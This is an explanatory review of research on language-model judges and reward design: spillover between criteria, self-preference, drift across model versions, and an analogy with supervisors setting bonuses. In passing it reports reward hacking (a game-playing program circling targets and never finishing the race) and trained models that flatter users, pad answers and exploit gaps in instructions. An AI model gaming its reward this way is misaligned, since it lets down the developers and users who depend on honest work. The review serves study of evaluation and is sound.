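*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) also compared separate and whole-rubric judging. Three inexpensive judges graded samples from seven benchmarks with human labels, including essays by language learners, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. They made 5,003 criterion judgments one at a time, and later repeated them while reading each rubric as a whole. The paper also tested two cheaper classifiers that return probabilities without writing text. Its main conclusions about how the classifiers compared with the judges were the same under both methods.

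Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, report that the number of criteria in each request affects both the quality of judgments and the results of training. The two findings are compatible, because Rao and Callison-Burch mainly asked whether the cheaper classifiers could replace the judges. Spillover from one criterion to another could change many scores without changing that answer. A more direct test of spillover would be to improve one quality of an answer, leave the others unchanged, and check whether their scores also rose.

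Spillover could also hide a conflict between criteria, so that the judge never has to weigh them. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of answers for which four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. They told four reasoning judges to name a winner only if one answer was at least as good on every criterion. The judges still named a winner in between 36 and 86 percent of their valid replies, and each time the judge had scored the winner at least as high on every criterion. Spillover would produce this pattern, but so would an ordinary disagreement between judges and raters about whether an answer was truthful or helpful. Adding weights to the rubric wouldn't fix the problem in either case.

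### Cues in the wording of a criterion

A judge might also respond to the criterion's wording more than to the answer. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained classifiers to predict a judge's pass/fail verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. The classifiers did better than chance, scoring above 0.5 and in some cases above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A criterion that requires an exact drug dose is harder to meet than one that requires a polite tone, so one can predict from the wording that more answers will fail it, even if the judge reads every answer carefully. Bagaria and colleagues argue that nobody should be able to predict the verdict from the rubric, which seems too strict for this reason.

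To address this objection, their second set of experiments kept the criterion the same and changed the answer. For each of 493 criteria, another model wrote one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge changed its verdict as expected in only 37.7 percent of the pairs. When the researchers kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8 percent of cases for one model's answers and 32.2 percent for another's.

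The judge seems to have ignored criteria, since noise alone wouldn't explain why it so often kept its original verdict. But some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, because a small model wrote them and the researchers' check may have missed mistakes. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, was also small and dated from 2024. GPT-6.1-sol made no errors on 400 presentations of TradeoffBench pairs without a conflict, though those tasks were much simpler than medical advice. The Qwen result is a good reason to test a cheap judge this way before using it, but it can't be generalized to stronger judges.

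### Consistency and agreement with people

Random error is a problem for model judges, though perhaps no worse than for people. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined benchmarks in which a judge rates answers from 0 to 5. It put the noise in comparisons between systems at 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark. The median improvement researchers had reported was only 0.28 points, so many of those improvements could be due to chance. On a matched test, however, model judges were more consistent with themselves than human experts were.

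A model judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found two judges in commercial use that nearly always repeated their earlier verdicts but had a severe bias toward answers in a particular position. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash with reasoning turned off gave the same verdict in all three runs on 99.0 percent of criteria, but matched the human labels on only 75.6 percent. Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs of such a judge would hardly improve its accuracy.

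Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges also share their mistakes. On all seven benchmark samples with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. For the learner essays, average agreement was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So even when several judges agree on a verdict, people might not. However, the human labelers worked from their own instructions and may have followed conventions that the judges' rubrics left out.

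A judge can agree with human raters for bad reasons, which weakens the defense developers usually give for their judges. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that methods using only the surface form of answers reproduced 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public datasets, compared with about 50 percent for guessing between two answers. A judge with 65 percent agreement might therefore have learned little more than to score longer or better-formatted answers higher.

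High agreement in a validation study can also come from easy comparisons. Pan and colleagues analyzed HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI systems on four criteria and then usually named an overall winner. In 22,437 of the 26,843 comparisons with a winner, one system was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. That system would win under any positive weights, and people chose it in all but 196 of these cases. A judge that scored the criteria exactly as people did, but chose at random in the remaining comparisons, would agree with them about 91 percent of the time without any information about how they make trade-offs.

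A better validation study would report agreement separately for comparisons in which the criteria conflict. It would also need each person's own criterion scores, because people disagree about those too. In MultiPref, another dataset that Pan and colleagues used, four people rated each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers picked a winner only when one answer was at least as good on all three criteria and better on at least one. This rule contradicted a person's overall choice in 16 of 2,707 cases when applied to that person's own scores, and in 780 when applied to the average scores of the other three people. The rule uses no weights, so a judge can disagree with someone more than a quarter of the time just because it scores the criteria differently.

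## How far the comparison between supervisors and AI evaluators holds

Firms leave bonus weights open partly because nobody can write down every trade-off in advance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that AI developers have the same problem. A complete contract would specify what an agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, careful drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Rewards for AI systems have gaps for similar reasons. For example, OpenAI rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game. The program scored highly by circling the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

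Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such gaps routine and largely unavoidable. They note that people sometimes leave a gap in a contract deliberately so that a third party with better information can fill it later. A supervisor who chooses bonus weights at the end of the year fills a similar gap for a firm, as does a model judge for a developer whose rubric lists criteria but no weights.

Other comparisons between AI and employment also concern contracts. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply an economic model of employees with several tasks to AI evaluators. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) likens an AI system that delegates work to an employer who pays for results. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, comes closer to comparing AI evaluators with human ones, but the human raters in that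 study grade essays rather than set bonuses. No study seems to have directly tested model judges against supervisors who weight scorecard measures, so most of what follows is argument by analogy.

### Judges compared with essay raters

Sunkavalli had 12 model judges score 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000, and had 11 of them also score 1,400 English essays. Most of the judges were harsher than human graders, whereas researchers have found leniency among supervisors. On the Portuguese essays, 11 judges gave lower average scores than the human graders, by up to 189 points, and one gave a higher average. On the English essays, every judge was harsher than two trained human raters. The two raters' average scores differed by about 1 percent of the scale, while the judges' averages were spread over 15 to 33 percent of it.

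Compression of scores may carry over to AI judges on some tasks. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes several earlier findings that model judges avoid extreme scores. Sunkavalli's judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of Portuguese essays and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. Errors in the human scores would produce part of this pattern, because almost any other grader would give a higher score to an essay that the first grader marked too low. Sunkavalli used two independent human raters to avoid this problem and found compression on two of four sets of English essays, none on one set, and the opposite on the other.

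There is no good evidence that model judges are more prone to spillover than people. A first comparison suggested they were, but the judges and the humans had rated different essays. When both rated the same traits of the same essays, no judge showed more spillover than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli still considers the question open because the estimates depend heavily on how they are calculated.

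### Drift toward profit and reliance on a few criteria

Over several quarters, financial results came to dominate bonuses at GFS. Model judges can also give little weight to criteria on their list, as Feuer and colleagues found with conciseness. In both cases, a firm or developer may believe a criterion counts when it has little effect on the outcome.

But a judge can neglect a criterion without drifting away from it. The weights that Cao and colleagues estimated for each model judge hardly changed between two halves of their data, and different judges gave the most weight to different qualities. GFS's supervisors, by contrast, drifted in the same direction, perhaps because their own bosses judged them on profit. Model judges have no profit target, so they lack one likely cause of that drift.

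The comparison works better for disagreement about weights. Cao and colleagues also asked seven people to judge a small set of answers, including 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed. On those pairs, any two people chose the same winner 57.6 percent of the time but agreed about individual qualities 92.8 percent of the time. On a much larger set of contested pairs, the models agreed about the winner 49.8 percent of the time and about individual qualities 84.3 percent of the time. The human sample is small, and its 21 pairs were chosen because they were contested. Still, both people and models seem able to agree about the strengths of two answers but disagree about which strengths matter more.

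When Cao and colleagues looked only at cases where two judges agreed on at least 20 qualities and disagreed on none, the judges still chose different winners 14.5 percent of the time. Two area directors at a bank could likewise accept every number on a scorecard and still disagree about who deserves the larger bonus.

### Favoritism and the judge's own model family

A model judge may prefer its own answers, a tendency called self-preference, or those of related models, although it has no friendships with the models it evaluates. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured the preference for related models' answers, using four families of older open-weight models. Judges from each family compared answers to 194 prompts in both orders, and no judge assessed an answer it had written. The table gives the share of comparisons that each family's answers won, with ties and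 contradictory verdicts counting as half a win.

| Family that wrote the answers | Share won with a judge from the same family | Average share won with the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The differences, which Awuni and colleagues calculated before rounding, average 6.7 points. Different judges need to be compared on the same family's answers because some families write better answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62 percent of their comparisons and other families' answers 46 percent on average. That 16-point gap overstates its bias, because the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers about the same share as other families' answers, but the other judges rated Yi's answers much lower, so comparing the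 Yi judge's shares across families would miss its bias.

Familiar wording may explain part of the preference. On average, the judges assigned roughly twice as much probability to each word or word fragment in answers from their own family. When Awuni and colleagues allowed for this, their estimate of the family effect fell by 61 percent, though they don't claim that familiarity causes the preference.

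Other estimates vary. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges favored their own answers and those of their model family, after adjusting for quality with an independent judge. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that two judges slightly favored their own families, by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a third was 2.8 points harder on its own family than the other judges were.

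Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found that self-preference varied even more among 20 models. They used pairs of answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal, and counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge chose a given answer when other models had written both. Eight judges favored their own work, nine favored other models' work, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1 percent of the time, against a baseline of 43.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3 percent of the time, against a baseline of 42.2 percent.

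Some of these differences could come from the styles the judges favor. The baseline corrects for how often a judge reaches a firm verdict, but only partly for which style it favors. A judge that rates long answers higher but writes short ones would seem biased against its own answers.

### Are the preferred outputs simply better?

A judge that writes excellent answers should often choose its own. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this objection on mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check the answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and were usually right to. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, when the largest Qwen model tested chose its own answer, it was right about 97 percent of the time.

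In the rarer cases where its own answer was wrong and the other was right, the same model still chose its own answer 86 percent of the time on mathematics and 73 percent on factual questions. A developer could therefore see high overall accuracy and miss how often the judge chooses its own wrong answers.

Even when a judge prefers its own wrong answer, the cause may not be favoritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge gets its own answer wrong mainly on hard questions, where it may also have trouble recognizing the right one. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3 percent of being better, only 6.5 points more than it gave the replacements. For Gemma 2 9B, the average was 43.5 percent and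 the gap was 22.9 points. Only about half of the results from earlier experiments remained statistically significant after this correction.

Precise criteria don't reliably remove self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether answers met criteria that a program could check. On coding problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as to pass failing code from unrelated models. This ratio compares small error rates, since GPT-5 was right on 97 percent of all the verdicts. A model that misunderstood a problem while writing the code might also misunderstand it while checking. On instructions such as avoiding commas, only two of the 12 judges clearly preferred their own answers.

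The effects can still matter for a ranking. On HealthBench, the set of health conversations, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points, although several judges did not favor themselves at all. These conversations had no correct verdicts, so they used a majority vote of five judges as the standard.

Favoritism is easier to demonstrate in model judges than at GFS, where the evidence was mostly complaints. Researchers can give several judges the same answers and know which model wrote each one. But the causes are probably different. In Prendergast and Topel's model, a supervisor's bias grows with the amount of money at stake because the supervisor cares what the favorite earns. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a model judge's bias comes from concern for who benefits, so reducing the consequences of its verdict would probably not reduce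 the bias.

### New quarters and new versions

GFS's supervisors changed their criteria from one period to the next, and an AI judge's verdicts can likewise change when its provider releases a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays, and in every pair the average score changed by more than chance could explain.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
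|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that graded one class with Sonnet 4.5 and the next with Sonnet 4.6 could mistake the change of judge for a sharp decline in writing. But a harsher judge doesn't necessarily use different weights. If every essay loses 133 points, the ranking stays the same. Sonnet 4.6's scores correlated with the human scores about as well as Sonnet 4.5's did (0.53 versus 0.51). The shift therefore resembles getting a stricter supervisor more than getting one who gives more weight to customer service.

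A more relevant comparison is between Gemma-3-27B and its successor, Gemma-4-31B, for which Cao and colleagues estimated different weights. These models also differ in size, but a developer who replaced one with the other could change what the evaluation rewards without editing the rubric.

Rewording a rubric can also change how judges rank from harshest to most lenient. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese rubric, the order stayed mostly the same (a correlation of 0.89), but paraphrasing the English rubric changed it more (0.56). Developers who compare results from different months would need to keep both the judge and the wording fixed.

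Some of the changes at GFS may have been sensible responses to new information, whereas a new judge version can apply different standards to an essay even though neither the essay nor the assignment has changed. But a change of version has a date, which makes it easier to detect than a supervisor's gradual change of mind. In Sunkavalli's tests, scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86 percent of the time. The smallest shift required about 100 essays.

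### Giving up discretion

GFS eventually abandoned its scorecard. AI developers can also reduce an evaluator's discretion, by fixing the weights in a rubric or by rewarding only results that a program can check. For example, a program can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one or run tests on code, and it will give identical answers the same reward, whichever model wrote them.

But a model trained this way may neglect whatever the program doesn't check. Wang and Huang describe how much each quality influences the trained model's behavior as

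influence = λ × (weight in the reward) + (1 − λ) × (true value to the developer).

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how much the reward, rather than the developer's real aims, drives behavior. A quality that the evaluator doesn't measure has no weight in the reward, so only the second term remains.

Suppose correctness and clarity each have a value of 1, but a program checks only correctness, which has a weight of 1. If λ is 0.5, correctness has an influence of 1 and clarity has an influence of 0.5. If each quality also rises with the square root of the effort the model spends on it, the effort spent on each is proportional to the square of its influence.

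| λ | Effort on correctness | Effort on clarity | Loss of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | None |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 23% |

The program in this example makes no mistakes, and the loss comes entirely from what it doesn't check, as with the earlier manager paid only for sales. Checkable rewards can therefore be too narrow, which is the problem scorecards were meant to fix.

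Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that developers should sometimes weaken or omit a reward they could measure well. For example, a self-driving car could be rewarded accurately for reaching its destination quickly, but a strong reward for speed might outweigh a much less reliable reward for being considerate to other drivers. A checkable reward can still be a good choice when someone only needs the correct answer to an equation, because there may be little else for the model to neglect.

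A rubric with fixed weights can cover more qualities than a program can, but it leaves more to judgment. Although the weights fix how much each criterion counts, an evaluator still has to decide whether an answer meets it, for example whether the answer is clear or considerate. A model judge may decide doubtful cases in favor of its own answer.

Wang and Huang argue that no evaluator can cover every quality that matters, whether it uses human ratings, a reward model or a set of rules. They expect the problem to get worse when models use tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. There are 45 pairs with 10 tools and 190 with 20. If a fifth of the pairs matter and each tool adds one more quality, the number of qualities to check rises from 19 to 58. One check per tool would cover 53 percent of them with 10 tools and 34 percent with 20.

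This calculation holds only if every quality needs its own check, but a single test of whether a finished program works can catch errors in many combinations of tools. The argument is a good reason to look for qualities that no check covers, but it doesn't show how much of the work goes unchecked in practice.

### A formula that nobody has read

Developers usually freeze a reward model while they use it to train another model, so it applies the same function to every answer. It is therefore more like a bonus plan with a fixed formula that nobody has read than a supervisor using discretion. Unlike a supervisor, who can learn about a flood or a computer failure and adjust a bonus, it can respond only to what it receives as input.

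Unlike most firms, a developer can examine the function in detail. Wang and Huang propose calculating how strongly a reward model responds to each quality and comparing this with how much the developer values it. If flattery raises the score by more than it should, training will probably produce too much flattery. The proposal is useful but hard to carry out, because a reward model scores text, and no single setting raises an answer's accuracy without changing its length or tone. Researchers would first have to produce answers that differ only in the quality being tested, and check that they do.

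Developers can rerun an AI evaluator after swapping two answers, hiding which model wrote them, or removing a paragraph. A supervisor asked to judge the same manager again will remember the first decision. Across the judges that Awuni and colleagues tested, 55.4 percent of comparisons produced a different winner when the answers changed places. Averaging the two verdicts cancels a simple preference for one position, but it also turns those comparisons into ties and discards any real information they contained.

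Leaving the weights unstated also protects less against gaming in AI training than in a firm. An employee gets a bonus a few times a year and has to guess which effort earned it. One pass through the medical questions that Gunjal and colleagues used for training would produce about 320,000 scores. Through trial and error, training can reinforce whatever raises the score, even if neither the model nor its developer could state the weights.

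Wang and Huang review evidence that even the most advanced models still flatter users, pad their answers and exploit gaps in their instructions. Fixing one problem often creates another in a quality nobody was monitoring. They also quote Lin, a former leader of the Qwen team, who warns that access to tools makes this kind of gaming much more dangerous. These reports fit the theory, though they don't show how much of the behavior comes from badly chosen weights and how much from qualities the evaluator left out.

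Self-preference could add to the problem when a model helps to judge its own training. Pombal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which models improve according to their own preferences but not at the task. Such a loop would resemble the drift at GFS more closely than anything researchers have found in a fixed judge.

### No promises and no complaints

Much of the economic theory of discretion concerns whether employees believe that a firm will pay what it promised. Training changes an AI model directly in response to the score, so the model doesn't need to believe anything. Belief can matter again for AI agents that work for rewards after training. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a bonus that arrives after the work can't sustain high effort from an agent with no memory or future, however large the bonus is. Giving the agent a lasting role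 makes it possible to reward good work later. This is a theoretical result about agents that respond to incentives, and it isn't evidence that current systems do.

Employees also know things that their contracts leave out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, because other people would object to breaking it and might demand payment. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase. Language models have read a lot about how people expect each other to behave, so they may recognize the problem better than this robot would. But a reward that doesn't penalize breaking vases could still train them to act as if they hadn't recognized it. Norms don't always restrain people either, as the car mechanics at Sears showed.

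GFS learned from employees' complaints that something was wrong with its bonus plan, whatever the supervisors' motives were. A model in training doesn't complain or resign because its evaluator seems unfair. A reward model could favor one style of answer throughout a training run while the scores it gave kept rising. Users might complain about the finished model later. To find the problem earlier, developers have to compare the model's answers with standards independent of the reward model, such as fresh human judgments.

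### Asking a judge to justify its verdict

In the experiments on bonus cuts, supervisors treated high and low performers more equally when they had to write a justification for top management. A developer can ask a model judge to reason before giving its verdict, but the judge has no career or manager, so any benefit would have to come from the reasoning itself or from people who read it.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning reduces AI judges' preference for their own answers. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of such a benefit after correcting for hard questions, and Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort didn't reduce self-preference on simple instructions.

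A more promising approach is to ask the judge to state any trade-off it made that the rubric left open, as Pan and colleagues recommend. A developer could then reject a verdict that depends on valuing brevity over safety, even if the judge applied that preference consistently. The stated reason might not be what produced the verdict, so the developer would still need to check it by changing the answers and running the judge again.

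### Adding a second evaluator

Review by other judges carries over fairly well to AI evaluators, but it has the same weakness as in firms when a committee's members share a point of view. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. The quality of the judges mattered more than the mix of families. Disagreement among the judges also helped to identify criteria that were especially vulnerable to self-preference.

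Awuni and colleagues found that altering a panel's makeup changed 18.5 percent of outcomes, relative to a panel that balanced the four families. Adding three more judges from one family might make a review look more thorough while giving that family's answers a larger advantage.

Asking one judge several times is a poor substitute. Sunkavalli found that repeated scoring made a judge's average more stable but did not remove its bias. Comparing the judge with human graders on 100 essays and correcting its average reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because the judge also disagreed with people about particular essays.

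### Publishing the weights

When a firm publishes the weights in its bonus plan, employees can game the plan more easily. A model in training can learn to exploit a reward without access to its weights, so keeping them secret protects a developer less than it protects a firm. Publishing them would let users see what the developer chose to reward, and disagree with it.

A judge given the weights in its instructions may still combine the criteria in its own way. A program can instead collect a separate score for each criterion and calculate the total. HealthBench uses fixed weights that the judge doesn't see, which at least prevents the judge from adjusting its verdict on a criterion according to how many points that criterion is worth.

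Separate scoring has its own benefits. In Sunkavalli's test with six inexpensive judges, asking about each aspect of an essay in a separate request roughly halved spillover. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then picked the answer that won on the majority of them. This reduced the measured bias by 31.5 percent on average, but it gave the five qualities equal weight, which a developer may not want.

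Developers who can't decide on weights could estimate them from people's choices. Cao and colleagues found that with 256 labeled comparisons from each dataset, reweighting beat additional training of the judge by 1.5 to 5.4 percentage points across four judges. With all the available training data, additional training did better for three of the four. Weights estimated this way also reproduce any biases in people's choices.

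A developer might prefer to publish a range of acceptable weights and leave close cases undecided. Pan and colleagues tested this approach on human ratings of AI systems, without a model judge. Limiting the weights let them name a winner in an additional 2.5 percent of cases. But those verdicts contradicted the rater's overall choice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent where one system was at least as good on every criterion. Publishing the range would let readers see what limits had been assumed, and a person could review the cases that depended on them.
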